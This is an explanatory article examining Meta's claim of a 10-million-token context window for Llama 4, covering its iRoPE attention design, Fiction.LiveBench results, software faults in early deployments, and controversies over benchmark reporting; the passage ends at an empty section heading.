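# Llama 4's 10-million-token context window and the independent tests of long-text comprehension

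## What did Meta claim about Llama 4's context window, and on what evidence?

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two large language models in its Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick. These models process text as tokens, each averaging about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the most tokens its developer says it can accept in one input, including documents, instructions and the conversation so far. Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens for Scout and 1 million for Maverick. Within days, Scout scored 15.6% and Maverick 28.1% on Fiction.LiveBench, an outside test of story comprehension, with texts of about 120,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

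A context window's size is the longest input the software will accept. Showing that the model can make good use of an input that long requires separate evidence.

### The announcement

Both models are mixtures of experts, networks that hold many parallel blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. According to Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, and each uses 17 billion per token. Scout, the smaller model, has the larger context window, but some later pages miss this difference. *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance*, a digest on DeepLearning.AI's forum, lists a 10-million-token window for both.

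Llama 3, the previous generation, had a maximum context window of 128,000 tokens. Three months before Llama 4, the Chinese developer MiniMax had announced a window of up to 4 million tokens in *MiniMax-01* (2025), so Meta's phrase "industry-leading" was fair with respect to size. Buntz (2025), in *Meta's Llama 4 spans extremes*, equated 10 million tokens to roughly 15,000 pages and quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the window "nearly infinite". In its announcement, Meta said the window could be used to summarise many documents together, work through a user's extensive activity to personalise tasks, and reason over vast codebases. All of these require a model to connect material scattered across the input, which is much harder than finding one passage in it.

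In the same announcement, Meta said it trained Scout at a length of 256,000 tokens, both in pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, and in post-training, where it learns to follow instructions. The advertised window is about 39 times longer, so the 10-million figure rests on length generalization, the ability to work on inputs longer than any seen in training. Hugging Face (2025), the main distributor of open models, wrote on release day that Meta had fine-tuned the instruction-following versions to support 1 million and 10 million tokens, which could suggest longer training inputs. Meta's own account is more direct, though it mentions an intermediate stage with specialised long-context datasets without giving their length.

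### How iRoPE handles long inputs

Meta argued that Llama 4 could handle longer texts than it was trained on because of an attention design it calls iRoPE. In an attention layer, the model computes a score between the current token and each earlier token. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. The scores carry no information about word order unless the designer adds it. The usual way is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the two tokens' vectors by angles that depend on their positions, so that the score varies with the distance between them. A model trained only on short distances can fail on longer ones because its training didn't include those rotations.

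In Llama 4, three of every four layers use RoPE and split the text into chunks of 8,192 tokens. In these local layers, a token can draw only on earlier tokens in its own chunk. The fourth layer is global, so each token can draw on all earlier tokens, and it has no position information. The default settings in Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation specify 48 layers, of which 36 are local and 12 are global. A 120,000-token novel fills about 15 chunks, so a clue in the first chapter can influence an answer about the last chapter only through the global layers.

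The advantage of this arrangement is that, however long the input, the RoPE layers never process a distance above 8,191 tokens, and the global layers have no position signal that could go out of range. But the attention weights in a global layer must add up to one, so each token's share shrinks as the input grows. To counter this, Meta scales the attention scores when the model is running, a step known as temperature scaling.

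The announcement gives no formula, but the released code does. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, multiplies each query vector in the global layers, and hence every score computed from it, by

1 + 0.1 × ln(floor((position + 1) / 8192) + 1)

where "position" is the token's place in the input and "floor" rounds down to a whole number. For the first 8,191 tokens the factor is exactly 1, so short inputs are unaffected. It then rises slowly, to about 1.27 at 120,000 tokens, 1.35 at 256,000 and 1.71 at 10 million.

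To see how much this helps in a simplified case, suppose one relevant token scores 10 and every other token scores 0. The table gives the share of attention that goes to the relevant token, and adds a weaker match that scores 5.

| Tokens in the input | Scaling factor | Score 10, no scaling | Score 10, with scaling | Score 5, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 73% | 73% | 1.8% |
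| 120,000 | 1.27 | 16% | 73% | 0.5% |
| 256,000 | 1.35 | 8% | 73% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 1.71 | 0.2% | 73% | 0.05% |

For the strong match, the scaling almost perfectly cancels the dilution, because 0.1 times a lead of 10 is 1 and the factor grows exactly as fast as the number of competing tokens. The weaker match is still diluted. Real attention scores are much messier, but the arithmetic suggests that the design should preserve sharp, obvious matches over long distances better than faint ones. A sentence that repeats the words of a question is likely to produce a sharp match, but a remark whose importance depends on three other chapters may well not.

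Whether the scaling is on also depends on who runs the model. vLLM turns it on by default only when the operator allows inputs above 32,768 tokens, and the operator can override that default.

### What Meta's tests can show

Meta supported the 10-million-token figure with two kinds of result, which it called "compelling" without giving scores in the text. The first was a needle test (needle in a haystack), in which the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. Passing shows that information from deep in the input reaches the answer, which is the job of the global layers, and a model that fails has no usable long window. But the question often shares words with the hidden sentence, in which case literal matching is enough and an ordinary text search would also pass. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *Llama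 4* (2025) that the field regards the needle test as necessary but not sufficient, and pointed to two harder tests, RULER and NoLiMa. *MiniMax-01* had already listed the artificial, simplified nature of long-text retrieval tests among its limitations.

Lambert also wrote that Meta had released no evaluation of the 10-million-token window beyond the needle test. That overlooks the second result, a measurement of cumulative negative log-likelihood (NLL) over 10 million tokens of code. NLL measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, given everything before it, summed or averaged over the text, so lower is better. When a model cannot handle long inputs, its predictions often get much worse once the text passes the training length. A curve that stays low out to 10 million tokens rules out that failure, which is evidence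 for the architecture.

A good curve is weak evidence of comprehension, though, because a model could produce one while missing nearly every long-range connection in a codebase. Most tokens are predictable from nearby text, especially in code, which is full of brackets, keywords and variable names that appeared a few lines earlier. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on something a million tokens back, and that the model gives each of these a probability of 1% where a perfect reader would be certain. Each miss adds about 4.6 to the total loss, in natural-log units, but raises the average by less than 0.005. The 36 local layers, which cover at most 8,192 tokens, could probably keep the average low with little help from the global ones.

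The third piece of evidence is a set of scores in the model card, the data sheet that accompanies the release, on Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). This benchmark tests whether a model can translate to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book, a word list and some paired sentences. Ruder's *True Zero-shot MT* explains that Kalamang is essentially absent from training data, so the model has to work from the materials in its input, which makes the task more realistic than a needle test. For a human comparison, the benchmark's first author, Garrett Tanzer, spent more than ten hours with the grammar book and then did the translations himself. The scores below, as reproduced by Hugging Face, use chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the character sequences of a translation overlap with those of a reference translation.

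| Material supplied | Scout, into Kalamang | Scout, into English | Maverick, into Kalamang | Maverick, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the book | 42.2 | 36.6 | 54.0 | 46.4 |
| Whole book | 39.7 | 36.3 | 50.8 | 46.7 |

Three of the four scores fall, by up to 3.2 points, when the model gets the whole book instead of half, and the fourth rises by 0.3. Differences this small mean little with only 50 test sentences in each direction, but there is no sign that either model benefited from the second half. Maverick scores higher than Scout in every comparison, although its context window is one tenth the size.

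The larger problem is the book's length. *MiniMax-01* puts half the book at about 81,000 tokens and the whole at about 133,000, both well within the 256,000-token context length used to train Scout, so MTOB doesn't test performance between 256,000 and 10 million tokens. It also doesn't test the reading of a long text quite as its name suggests. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's example sentences from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. For translation into English, the examples alone, less than a fifth of the book, scored 34.7 on a related measure, compared with 34.4 for the whole book, 27.5 for the explanations alone and 12.7 for no material at all. The supplied text therefore helps a great deal, but nearly all of the help comes from sentence pairs that the model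 can imitate.

Meta reported all of these results itself. On its product page, *Llama 4*, it calls the long-context scores "internal runs" and says that developers of general-purpose models do not traditionally report such tests. In August 2026, the page still advertised the 10-million-token window for "seamless long document analysis".

### The objection from training length

The best-known early criticism came from Andriy Burkov, who writes machine learning textbooks. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, he called the 10-million-token window "virtual" because, he said, Meta had trained no model on prompts longer than 256,000 tokens. He said that longer prompts would produce low-quality output most of the time.

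Burkov's premise agrees with what Meta said about Scout, but his conclusion does not follow directly, since models sometimes work beyond their training length. Meta built iRoPE for that purpose. The "i" stands for "interleaved" and also, according to the announcement, for the long-term goal of "infinite" context. *V2PE* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, reports that a model trained on sequences of 256,000 tokens could process 1 million. That is a fourfold extension, about what Maverick's window requires, whereas Scout's requires a 39-fold one. Researchers who want windows of that order have often used the more laborious method of further pre-training, as Xu, Ping and colleagues did in *From 128K to 4M* to extend a Llama 3.1 model to 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. Meta published nothing showing that comprehension survives a 39-fold extension, so Burkov's scepticism on that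 point was reasonable, although the quoted post contains a prediction and no measurements.

But his objection cannot explain the Fiction.LiveBench scores, which came from texts of about 120,000 tokens, less than half the length at which Meta trained Scout.

### The hardware that long inputs needed

Few people could have checked the 10-million-token claim in April 2025 because of the memory required. As a model processes a text, it stores numbers for every token in every attention layer to use when processing later tokens, so the memory needed grows in proportion to the input. With the default settings in Hugging Face's documentation and 16-bit numbers, this comes to about 197 kilobytes per token if all 48 layers keep the whole text, or nearly 2 terabytes for 10 million tokens. Software that keeps the whole text only for the 12 global layers still needs about 490 gigabytes. One H100, the Nvidia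 processor standard in data centres at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta advertised that Scout fits on a single H100, which is true of a compressed version with shorter inputs but not with the full 10-million-token window.

vLLM's developers reported at launch that eight H100s could serve Scout with inputs of up to 1 million tokens, and eight of the newer H200s up to 3.6 million. For Maverick the figures were about 430,000 and 1 million. They recommended spreading the work over several machines to reach 10 million. Meta's own sample notebook, which Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, quoted, gave a limit of 1.4 million tokens for Scout on eight H100s.

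Most users reach such models through inference providers, companies that run a model with their own software and settings. Willison found on release day that Groq and Fireworks limited Scout to 128,000 tokens, and Together limited it to 328,000. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey named after Meta's announcement, reports that Amazon later offered 3.5 million tokens, while Cloudflare started at 131,000.

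## What did Fiction.LiveBench measure, and how did Llama 4 score?

Fiction.LiveBench tests whether a language model can follow a story well enough to answer questions that the text never answers outright. Fiction.live, a website where writers share and discuss serial fiction, runs the test and publishes the scores. No model developer designed or ran the test.

### How the test works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, describes the test as 36 questions about 30 stories from the site. Each story has several versions, ranging from nearly the shortest possible to the original, and all of them keep the key details. A model gets a separate score for each length. Because the questions stay the same, a lower score on the longer versions suggests that the length of the text caused the drop.

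Dan Cleary's *Do long context windows actually work?* reproduces one of the prompts. The prompt gives the model a story set in 2097 under an authoritarian empire, then asks, "Finish the sentence, what names would Jerome list?" The model has to work out which names Jerome would give, which may differ from those a reader would give. It has no list of options, so a blind guess would almost never succeed.

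An invented example shows the difficulty. In chapter 1 of a novel, Ines hides a necklace in the piano stool and tells only her brother, Tomas. He goes to sea in chapter 4. In chapter 9, while alone in the house, Ines moves the necklace to the case of the hall clock. Tomas comes home in chapter 30, and an inspector asks him where the necklace is. Tomas answers honestly. Where does he tell the inspector to look?

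The answer is the piano stool. A search for "necklace" finds both hiding places, and the more recent passage, which gives the true location, leads to the wrong answer. A reader has to notice that Tomas was away in chapter 9 and that nobody has told him since. No sentence states the second point, so the reader has to infer it from everything between chapters 9 and 30. The answer could change if, say, Ines wrote to her brother in chapter 20 that the old clock keeps secrets better than the piano did. That line doesn't mention the necklace, the inspector or Tomas by name, so a search for words from the question would miss it. In a needle test, by contrast, the hidden sentence is the answer.

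### The scores at 120,000 tokens

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported the results two days after the release. On texts of about 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Fiction.live called Scout's performance "downright atrocious" and saw no improvement in Maverick over Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released four months earlier.

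These texts fill only 1.2% of Scout's advertised window and are within the length Meta trained it on, so the score does not directly measure performance at 10 million tokens. A model that answers most questions about a novel incorrectly seems unlikely to do better on a text 80 times as long, but Fiction.live did not test that.

The test is also small. The three scores match 5, 9 and 29 correct answers out of 32, and 32 is the only total up to 36 that produces all three percentages. This suggests that the test had 32 questions at this length and that each model answered each question once, though Fiction.live has not confirmed it. Perhaps the stories behind the other four questions were too short to have a 120,000-token version.

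With so few questions, luck matters. A standard way to allow for it is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed score. For a share *p* of correct answers out of *n*, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Model | Score | Correct answers, if out of 32 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.6% | 29 | 76–97% |
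| Maverick | 28.1% | 9 | 16–45% |
| Scout | 15.6% | 5 | 7–32% |

Scout's and Maverick's results overlap too much for the test to rank them. Both models faced the same questions, so their answers can be compared one by one, but this more sensitive comparison doesn't separate them either. In the case most favourable to Maverick, it correctly answered four questions that Scout missed, and Scout correctly answered none that Maverick missed. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided by chance one time in eight.

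Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Maverick and Gemini. Even if Maverick answered all three of the questions that Gemini missed, the most favorable assumption for Maverick, Gemini would still lead by 23 to 3 on the questions where the two disagreed. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 11,000 tries. A few questions share a story, so the true uncertainty is a little larger than these figures imply, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. The intervals do not account for faults in the software that served the models, which would lower a score regardless of the number of questions.

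### Short texts and long ones

Scout's score of 15.6% could mean that it handles this kind of question well in short texts but poorly in long ones, or that it handles them poorly at any length. Its scores on short texts help distinguish between these explanations.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%, by fitting a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length. It did this for Fiction.LiveBench and for MRCR, a test of retrieving the right passage from a long conversation, and averaged the two lengths. Scout's average is 464 tokens, or about 350 words. Neither length can be more than twice the average, so Scout's fitted accuracy on Fiction.LiveBench must fall to 80% before about 930 tokens.

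A 930-token text fits within one 8,192-token chunk of Llama 4's local layers, so mistakes at this length come from a weakness in following the story, not from the parts of the design that Meta built for long inputs.

A rough calculation suggests that this weakness explains much of Scout's low final score. Epoch discards any length below 50 tokens, so the calculation assumes that Scout reaches 80% somewhere between 50 and 930 tokens. A straight line from there to 15.6% at 120,000 tokens, on the same logarithmic scale, gives a score of 38% to 51% at 8,192 tokens. By this estimate, Scout lost more than half of its 84 missing points within the length of a single chunk, and another 22 to 36 points beyond it. The real curve may not be straight, so the split is approximate. But Scout seems to have had both problems, and the first would have lowered its scores on short stories as well as novels.

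### Models that do not reason first

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an awkward comparison because it writes out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, in which it can collect the clues and check who knows what. Llama 4 answers straight away, and Epoch's figures let us compare it with other models that do the same. The lengths below are again averages over Fiction.LiveBench and MRCR.

| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Reasons first | Length at which accuracy falls to 80% (tokens) |
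|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 128,000 | No | 175 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | No | 464 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 million | No | 474 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | No | 687 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200,000 | No | 2,341 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | No | 2,434 |
| GPT-4.5 | 128,000 | No | 6,746 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200,000 | Yes | 11,250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 1 million | Yes | 122,505 |
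| o3 | 200,000 | Yes | 125,941 |

Reasoning before answering makes a large difference. The version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons (Epoch's label suggests it was allowed 8,000 tokens to do so) holds 80% accuracy on inputs almost five times as long as the version that doesn't. Some of the gap between Llama 4 and Gemini therefore reflects the fact that Gemini reasons first and Llama 4 does not. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 don't reason first either, and GPT-4.1 stays above 80% on inputs about five times as long as Scout does, and GPT-4.5 on inputs about fourteen times as long.

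Small differences in the last column mean little. Epoch lists the 25 March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, at 122,505 tokens and at 13,643. When a model's accuracy declines slowly, a change of a few points moves the crossing a long way. The figures therefore show no clear improvement from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, but they don't show that Llama 4 was worse. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Scout* page also shows little difference on Fiction.LiveBench, with 36% for Scout and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B. Those percentages equal 13 and 12 correct answers out of 36. Neither is possible with 32 questions, so they probably come from texts shorter than 120,000 tokens.

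We also can't infer much about how a model will score on longer texts from how early it falls to 80%. DeepSeek-V3 falls to 80% at a shorter length than either Llama 4 model, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* (2025) calls Llama 4's performance "historically bad" and reports that its result was the worst Fiction.live had seen, even at 60,000 tokens.

### Objections to the test

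Within days of Llama 4's release, Maxim Saplin, a developer who runs a chess benchmark for language models, set out the main doubts about Fiction.LiveBench in *Llama 4 - 10M Context? Coding? Decent Follow-up?* (2025). He liked the idea of the test and made a sorted version of its results, which put Llama 4 at the bottom. But he objected that Fiction.live had published no code or technical report. He could not tell how many questions there were or how long the story was in the column labelled "0" tokens, and he asked why the site did not rank models by their average score. He wrote that he would question the findings if the implementation was as careless as the presentation.

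Epoch's later description settles the number of questions and partly explains the "0" column, which presumably shows scores for the shortest version of each story. The weakest objection was the request for a ranking by average, because an average over all lengths would hide the difference between a model that scores badly even on short texts and one that gets worse as the texts get longer.

The missing code and report are a more serious problem, because without them an outsider cannot check who wrote the questions, whether the shortened stories keep every necessary clue, or how the scoring treats a list with one name missing. Epoch AI's description does not supply these details, since Epoch copies the scores from Fiction.live's leaderboard. Epoch says it has less insight into the method of benchmarks run by others and relies on their creators to verify the results. For GPQA Diamond, a science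 test that it runs itself, Epoch tests most models 16 times and publishes the code and the models' answers.

Mowshowitz called Fiction.LiveBench a private benchmark. Some secrecy can be justified, because developers cannot easily train a model on questions they have never seen. But Fiction.live could have published its scoring rules, its settings and the number of questions at each length without giving away any answers.

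An ambiguous question or a harsh scoring rule could easily change a model's score by two or three answers, enough to reorder models with similar scores. It could hardly produce the 20-answer gap between Maverick and Gemini, because both models faced the same questions and Gemini got nearly all of them right. Gemini's score also shows that the long versions still contained the information needed to answer. A fault that affected only the Llama models could produce a gap that large, and the published scores don't rule one out.

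### Later results

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, eleven days after Llama 4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reported that o3 was the first model to score 100% at this length. The article gives the length as 128,000 tokens, but it evidently refers to the same set of texts, because it reports the same 90.6% for Gemini. If there were 32 questions, o3 answered three more correctly than Gemini, too few to show that it understands long texts better.

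By June 2025, Fiction.live had added texts of 192,000 tokens, still within Scout's training length. The Decoder reported that o3's accuracy fell sharply at that length, while a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI limited o3's context window to 200,000 tokens, which left at most 8,000 for its reasoning and answer, whereas Gemini's window held 1 million. Cleary found the same drop in o3-pro, a stronger version of o3. At the time of his survey, xAI's Grok 4 led the ranking. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were the best of the models that answer without reasoning first.

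In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still listed the test among the 59 benchmarks behind Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. The best score on Epoch's site was then 97%, which would be 35 correct answers out of 36 and leaves little room to distinguish the strongest models.

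## How did Meta respond, and could faulty software explain the scores?

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, and Fiction.live had posted its table of scores by the next day. On 7 April Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied to critics on X. He said the "mixed quality" people were seeing came from the software of the services hosting the models, and he expected it to take "several days for all the public implementations to get dialed in". He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test sets, the questions that benchmarks use to score models.

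In his statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, Al-Dahle doesn't mention long inputs, the 10-million-token window or Fiction.LiveBench. He was facing many kinds of complaints, including an anonymous accusation that Meta had cheated and a user's test that put Maverick at 16% on aider polyglot, a set of 225 coding tasks, well below older models of similar size. Meta appears never to have responded specifically to the long-context results, although Al-Dahle's explanation reads like a reply to them in The Decoder's article because it comes just below the story scores.

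Meta also did not withdraw the claim. In August 2026 its developer page still listed "Unparalleled long context" among Llama 4's capabilities, along with the 10-million-token figure, and the Kalamang translation scores were still the only long-context results there. This may reflect neglect more than a decision to stand by the claim. By then the page's menu put a newer family of models, Muse, ahead of Llama, and the benchmark table had an obvious error. It had two rows for DocVQA, a test of reading documents, with 94.4 for Maverick in one and 69.8 in the other. The lower score probably belongs to GPQA Diamond, which is mentioned in the notes but missing from the table.

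### What was wrong with the software

Al-Dahle was right that some services were running the models badly. On release day Willison asked Scout, through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other providers, to summarise an online discussion. He got 20,000 tokens of gibberish that ended by repeating "The reason)" over and over. When he later sent the same prompt directly to Groq, Scout returned a coherent but short summary.

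Over the following days developers found and repaired several faults. The one with the best measurements concerned query-key normalisation. An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel, and each head compares its own query vector for the current token with its own key vectors for earlier tokens. Before the comparison, the software brings each vector *x* to a standard size by dividing it by

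√(mean(x²) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each head needs its own mean. vLLM's first version shared the normalisation across all heads, so heads with naturally large vectors produced scores that were too high, and heads with small vectors produced scores that were too low. If a head's queries and keys are both twice the shared average, for example, its scores come out four times too high, and softmax then gives nearly all the attention to the top match.

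According to Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, fixing this fault raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.58% to 71.53%. Unsloth doesn't name the model, but it is probably Scout, for which Meta reported 74.3%. If so, the fix closed about half the gap between vLLM's result and Meta's.

Unsloth also found programs that set ε to 0.000001 instead of the 0.00001 in Meta's configuration file. This can hardly have mattered, because for a vector whose mean square is 0.01, the mistake changes the result by less than 0.05%. The error reaches a third only when the mean square is as small as 0.00001.

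Scout's RoPE settings were also wrong, and this time the mistake was in Meta's own code. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in each vector. Some pairs make a full turn every few tokens, while others take millions of tokens. Scout is supposed to slow the slowest pairs further. A fix to Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its models, raises the slowing factor from 8 to 16 and changes a second setting that determines which pairs are slowed. The settings work out as follows for Scout's vectors, which have 128 numbers per head.

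| Tokens per full turn, before slowing | Number of pairs | Speed with the original settings | Speed with the corrected settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,048 | 29 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,048 to 8,192 | 6 | 19–83% | 100% |
| Over 8,192 | 29 | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The six pairs in the middle row were affected most. In the worst of them, two tokens 3,000 positions apart should differ by about 161 degrees, but the original settings gave 31 degrees. According to a comment in the code, these values should ideally have come from the model's settings file, but Meta had already "shipped the models everywhere". Ashwin Bharambe made the correction on 9 April (*Commit graph*, 2025), at least three days after Fiction.live posted its scores.

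A team at Meta also implemented the model's architecture for vLLM, whose developers thanked the team in their launch post. The "public implementations" that Al-Dahle blamed were therefore partly Meta's own work.

### Which faults could hurt long inputs most?

None of these three faults gets steadily worse as the input grows. Normalisation treats each token separately, and the rotary error grows only with the distance between two tokens in the same chunk, which never exceeds 8,191 tokens. Two other problems matter only beyond that length.

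The more likely cause is temperature scaling, the step that sharpens attention in the global layers as the input grows. vLLM launched with it switched off. The original launch post recommended it for inputs above 32,000 tokens in a list of tips near the end, but the commands that readers would copy, including the one for running Scout with 1 million tokens, left it off. vLLM's *Update llama4 documentation to use the right settings for long context* added the setting to all four commands. Fang's *remove attn_temperature_tuning in default user guide* then removed it from all but the 1-million-token command for Scout.

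Version 0.8.4 of vLLM, released later in April with "important accuracy fixes for Llama4 models", turned the switch on automatically for long contexts. In June, Zhong (2025) noted in *Update attn_temperature_tuning* that Hugging Face's software now also had it on by default.

A server with the scaling off could easily have missed clues that the model would otherwise have used, since even the strong match in the earlier example drops from 73% of the attention to 16% at 120,000 tokens. The operator might not have noticed, because the scaling doesn't affect short prompts and a quick check with them would have looked normal.

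The other problem was that some of vLLM's interchangeable modules for computing attention did not yet support iRoPE. Version 0.8.4 added a warning about this. With such a module, the local layers presumably treated the whole input as one chunk and so processed distances between tokens that they had not been trained on, which iRoPE is meant to prevent. On Scout's Hugging Face page, a user reported a similar-sounding bug, in which the model failed on sequences longer than 8,192 tokens under some attention settings.

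vLLM also repaired a crash that occurred when a single request came close to the server's maximum length. A 120,000-token story might have triggered it on a server limited to 128,000 tokens. But a crash produces no answer at all, and Fiction.live would probably have noticed.

### How much could the faults explain?

Fiction.live tested the models before developers made these repairs, so any of the faults could have affected its scores. Running the test again on repaired software would show how much the faults mattered, but nobody appears to have done so. Epoch AI also lists scores for the test, but it copied them from Fiction.live.

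Digits, an accounting software company, published the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It had found Scout worse than Llama 3.3 70B on its own benchmark and tested it again with a repaired version of vLLM. Digits' *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* reports that Scout's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 51.9%, overtaking Llama 3.3, while its hallucination rate rose from 0.46% to 0.58%. Digits concluded that the poor results "weren't inherent to the model architecture". That conclusion is too strong, because the newer software removed only about a tenth of Scout's errors. If Fiction.LiveBench had 32 questions at 120,000 tokens, a gain of 5.5 points would give Scout about two more correct answers, for a total of seven, compared with 29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

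However, Digits did not report results by input length, and its benchmark may contain few or no long inputs. The faults that occur only beyond 8,192 tokens could have lowered Scout's and Maverick's scores on a novel by much more than 5.5 points.

These software faults can't explain why both models did poorly on short stories. By Epoch's figures, both must have fallen to 80% accuracy on Fiction.LiveBench before about 950 tokens, far too early for the faults to matter. Maverick is the clearer case, because it doesn't use the rotary settings that Meta got wrong for Scout. vLLM's developers also measured Maverick's accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 80.2% to 80.4%, depending on the hardware, against the 80.5% that Meta reported. So vLLM could run Maverick almost as Meta intended on short questions, yet Maverick's accuracy on short stories fell about as early as Scout's. Unless Fiction.live's provider had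 some further fault, Maverick was weak at this kind of question. Faulty software may well have lowered the scores at 120,000 tokens, perhaps by a lot, but fixing it alone would probably not have brought either model near Gemini.

### An error by an outside evaluator

The software that runs a test can be faulty too. Unsloth found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small earlier model, scores about 68% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, but that implementing the test incorrectly can lower the score to 35%.

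A mistake of this kind lowered Llama 4's scores in its first week. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, initially gave Scout 36 points and Maverick 49 on its Intelligence Index, which combines seven tests. Its scoring program did not accept multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A". Once the company allowed that wording, Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50, The Decoder reported on 9 April. According to Unsloth, the same phrase appears in the MMLU tests Meta used for Llama 3, so Scout may have learned it in training.

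The Decoder attributed the change to two of the seven tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. If all seven have roughly equal weight, Scout's scores on those two must have risen by an average of more than 20 points. Artificial Analysis had been marking many correct answers wrong because of how Scout phrased them.

This weakens one defence of Fiction.LiveBench, that every model faced the same questions. A scoring rule that rejects a certain phrasing can lower one model's score much more than another's. One such rule lowered Scout's score by seven points and Maverick's by only one, although Meta trained both. Fiction.LiveBench asks models to answer in their own words, which leaves more room for such mistakes, though there is no evidence that Fiction.live made one.

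### The Maverick that ranked second

The best-known controversy over Llama 4's benchmarks concerned LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In its announcement, Meta reported a rating of 1417 for Maverick, second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had tested "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version tuned for chat that it had not released. Meta did call it an "experimental chat version" in the announcement, though Willison missed the phrase on his first reading. Nathan Lambert, the Allen Institute researcher, called the presentation "sneaky".

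On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that LMArena was updating its policies as a result. The published answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoji. The experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena's optional correction for length and formatting was switched on. LMArena then tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

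The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder noted that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meta also hadn't clearly broken a rule. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not plainly warn people that the rating did not apply to the model they could download.

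Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, raised the subject again in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit", and reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the generative AI organisation, which Al-Dahle had led at the time of the release. LeCun was a senior insider, so his account carries some weight, but he had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama, and he was leaving in open disagreement with the company's direction.

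LMArena's ratings reflect which answers people prefer in a chat, and LeCun did not mention long inputs in his reported remarks, so neither concerns the 10-million-token claim.

### The allegation about test sets

Picking a different variant for each benchmark also differs from training on test sets. Every score is still a real measurement of some model, but the company misleads readers by implying that all the scores came from a single model. A model trained on the test questions may remember the answers, so even a correctly reported score is weak evidence of its ability.

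The claim that Meta had done this came from an anonymous post on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum. The writer, supposedly a Meta researcher, alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training. In the version quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer also claimed to have handed in their resignation over this, and to have heard that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason.

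That rumour probably refers to Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of research who had announced her departure the week before, but it fits poorly with VentureBeat's reporting. Pineau worked in a separate research organisation, wrote of her "admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers, and promoted the release of Llama 4 that weekend.

Nobody has verified the allegation, and LeCun's remarks don't support it, because he was describing the use of different models. The faulty software may have made it easier to believe. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that disappointing results, particularly on different cloud services, had fuelled the speculation. Even if the allegation were true, it would help explain high scores on public benchmarks, whose questions Meta could have obtained, but not why the models did so badly on Fiction.live's private questions.

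## What did later independent tests find?

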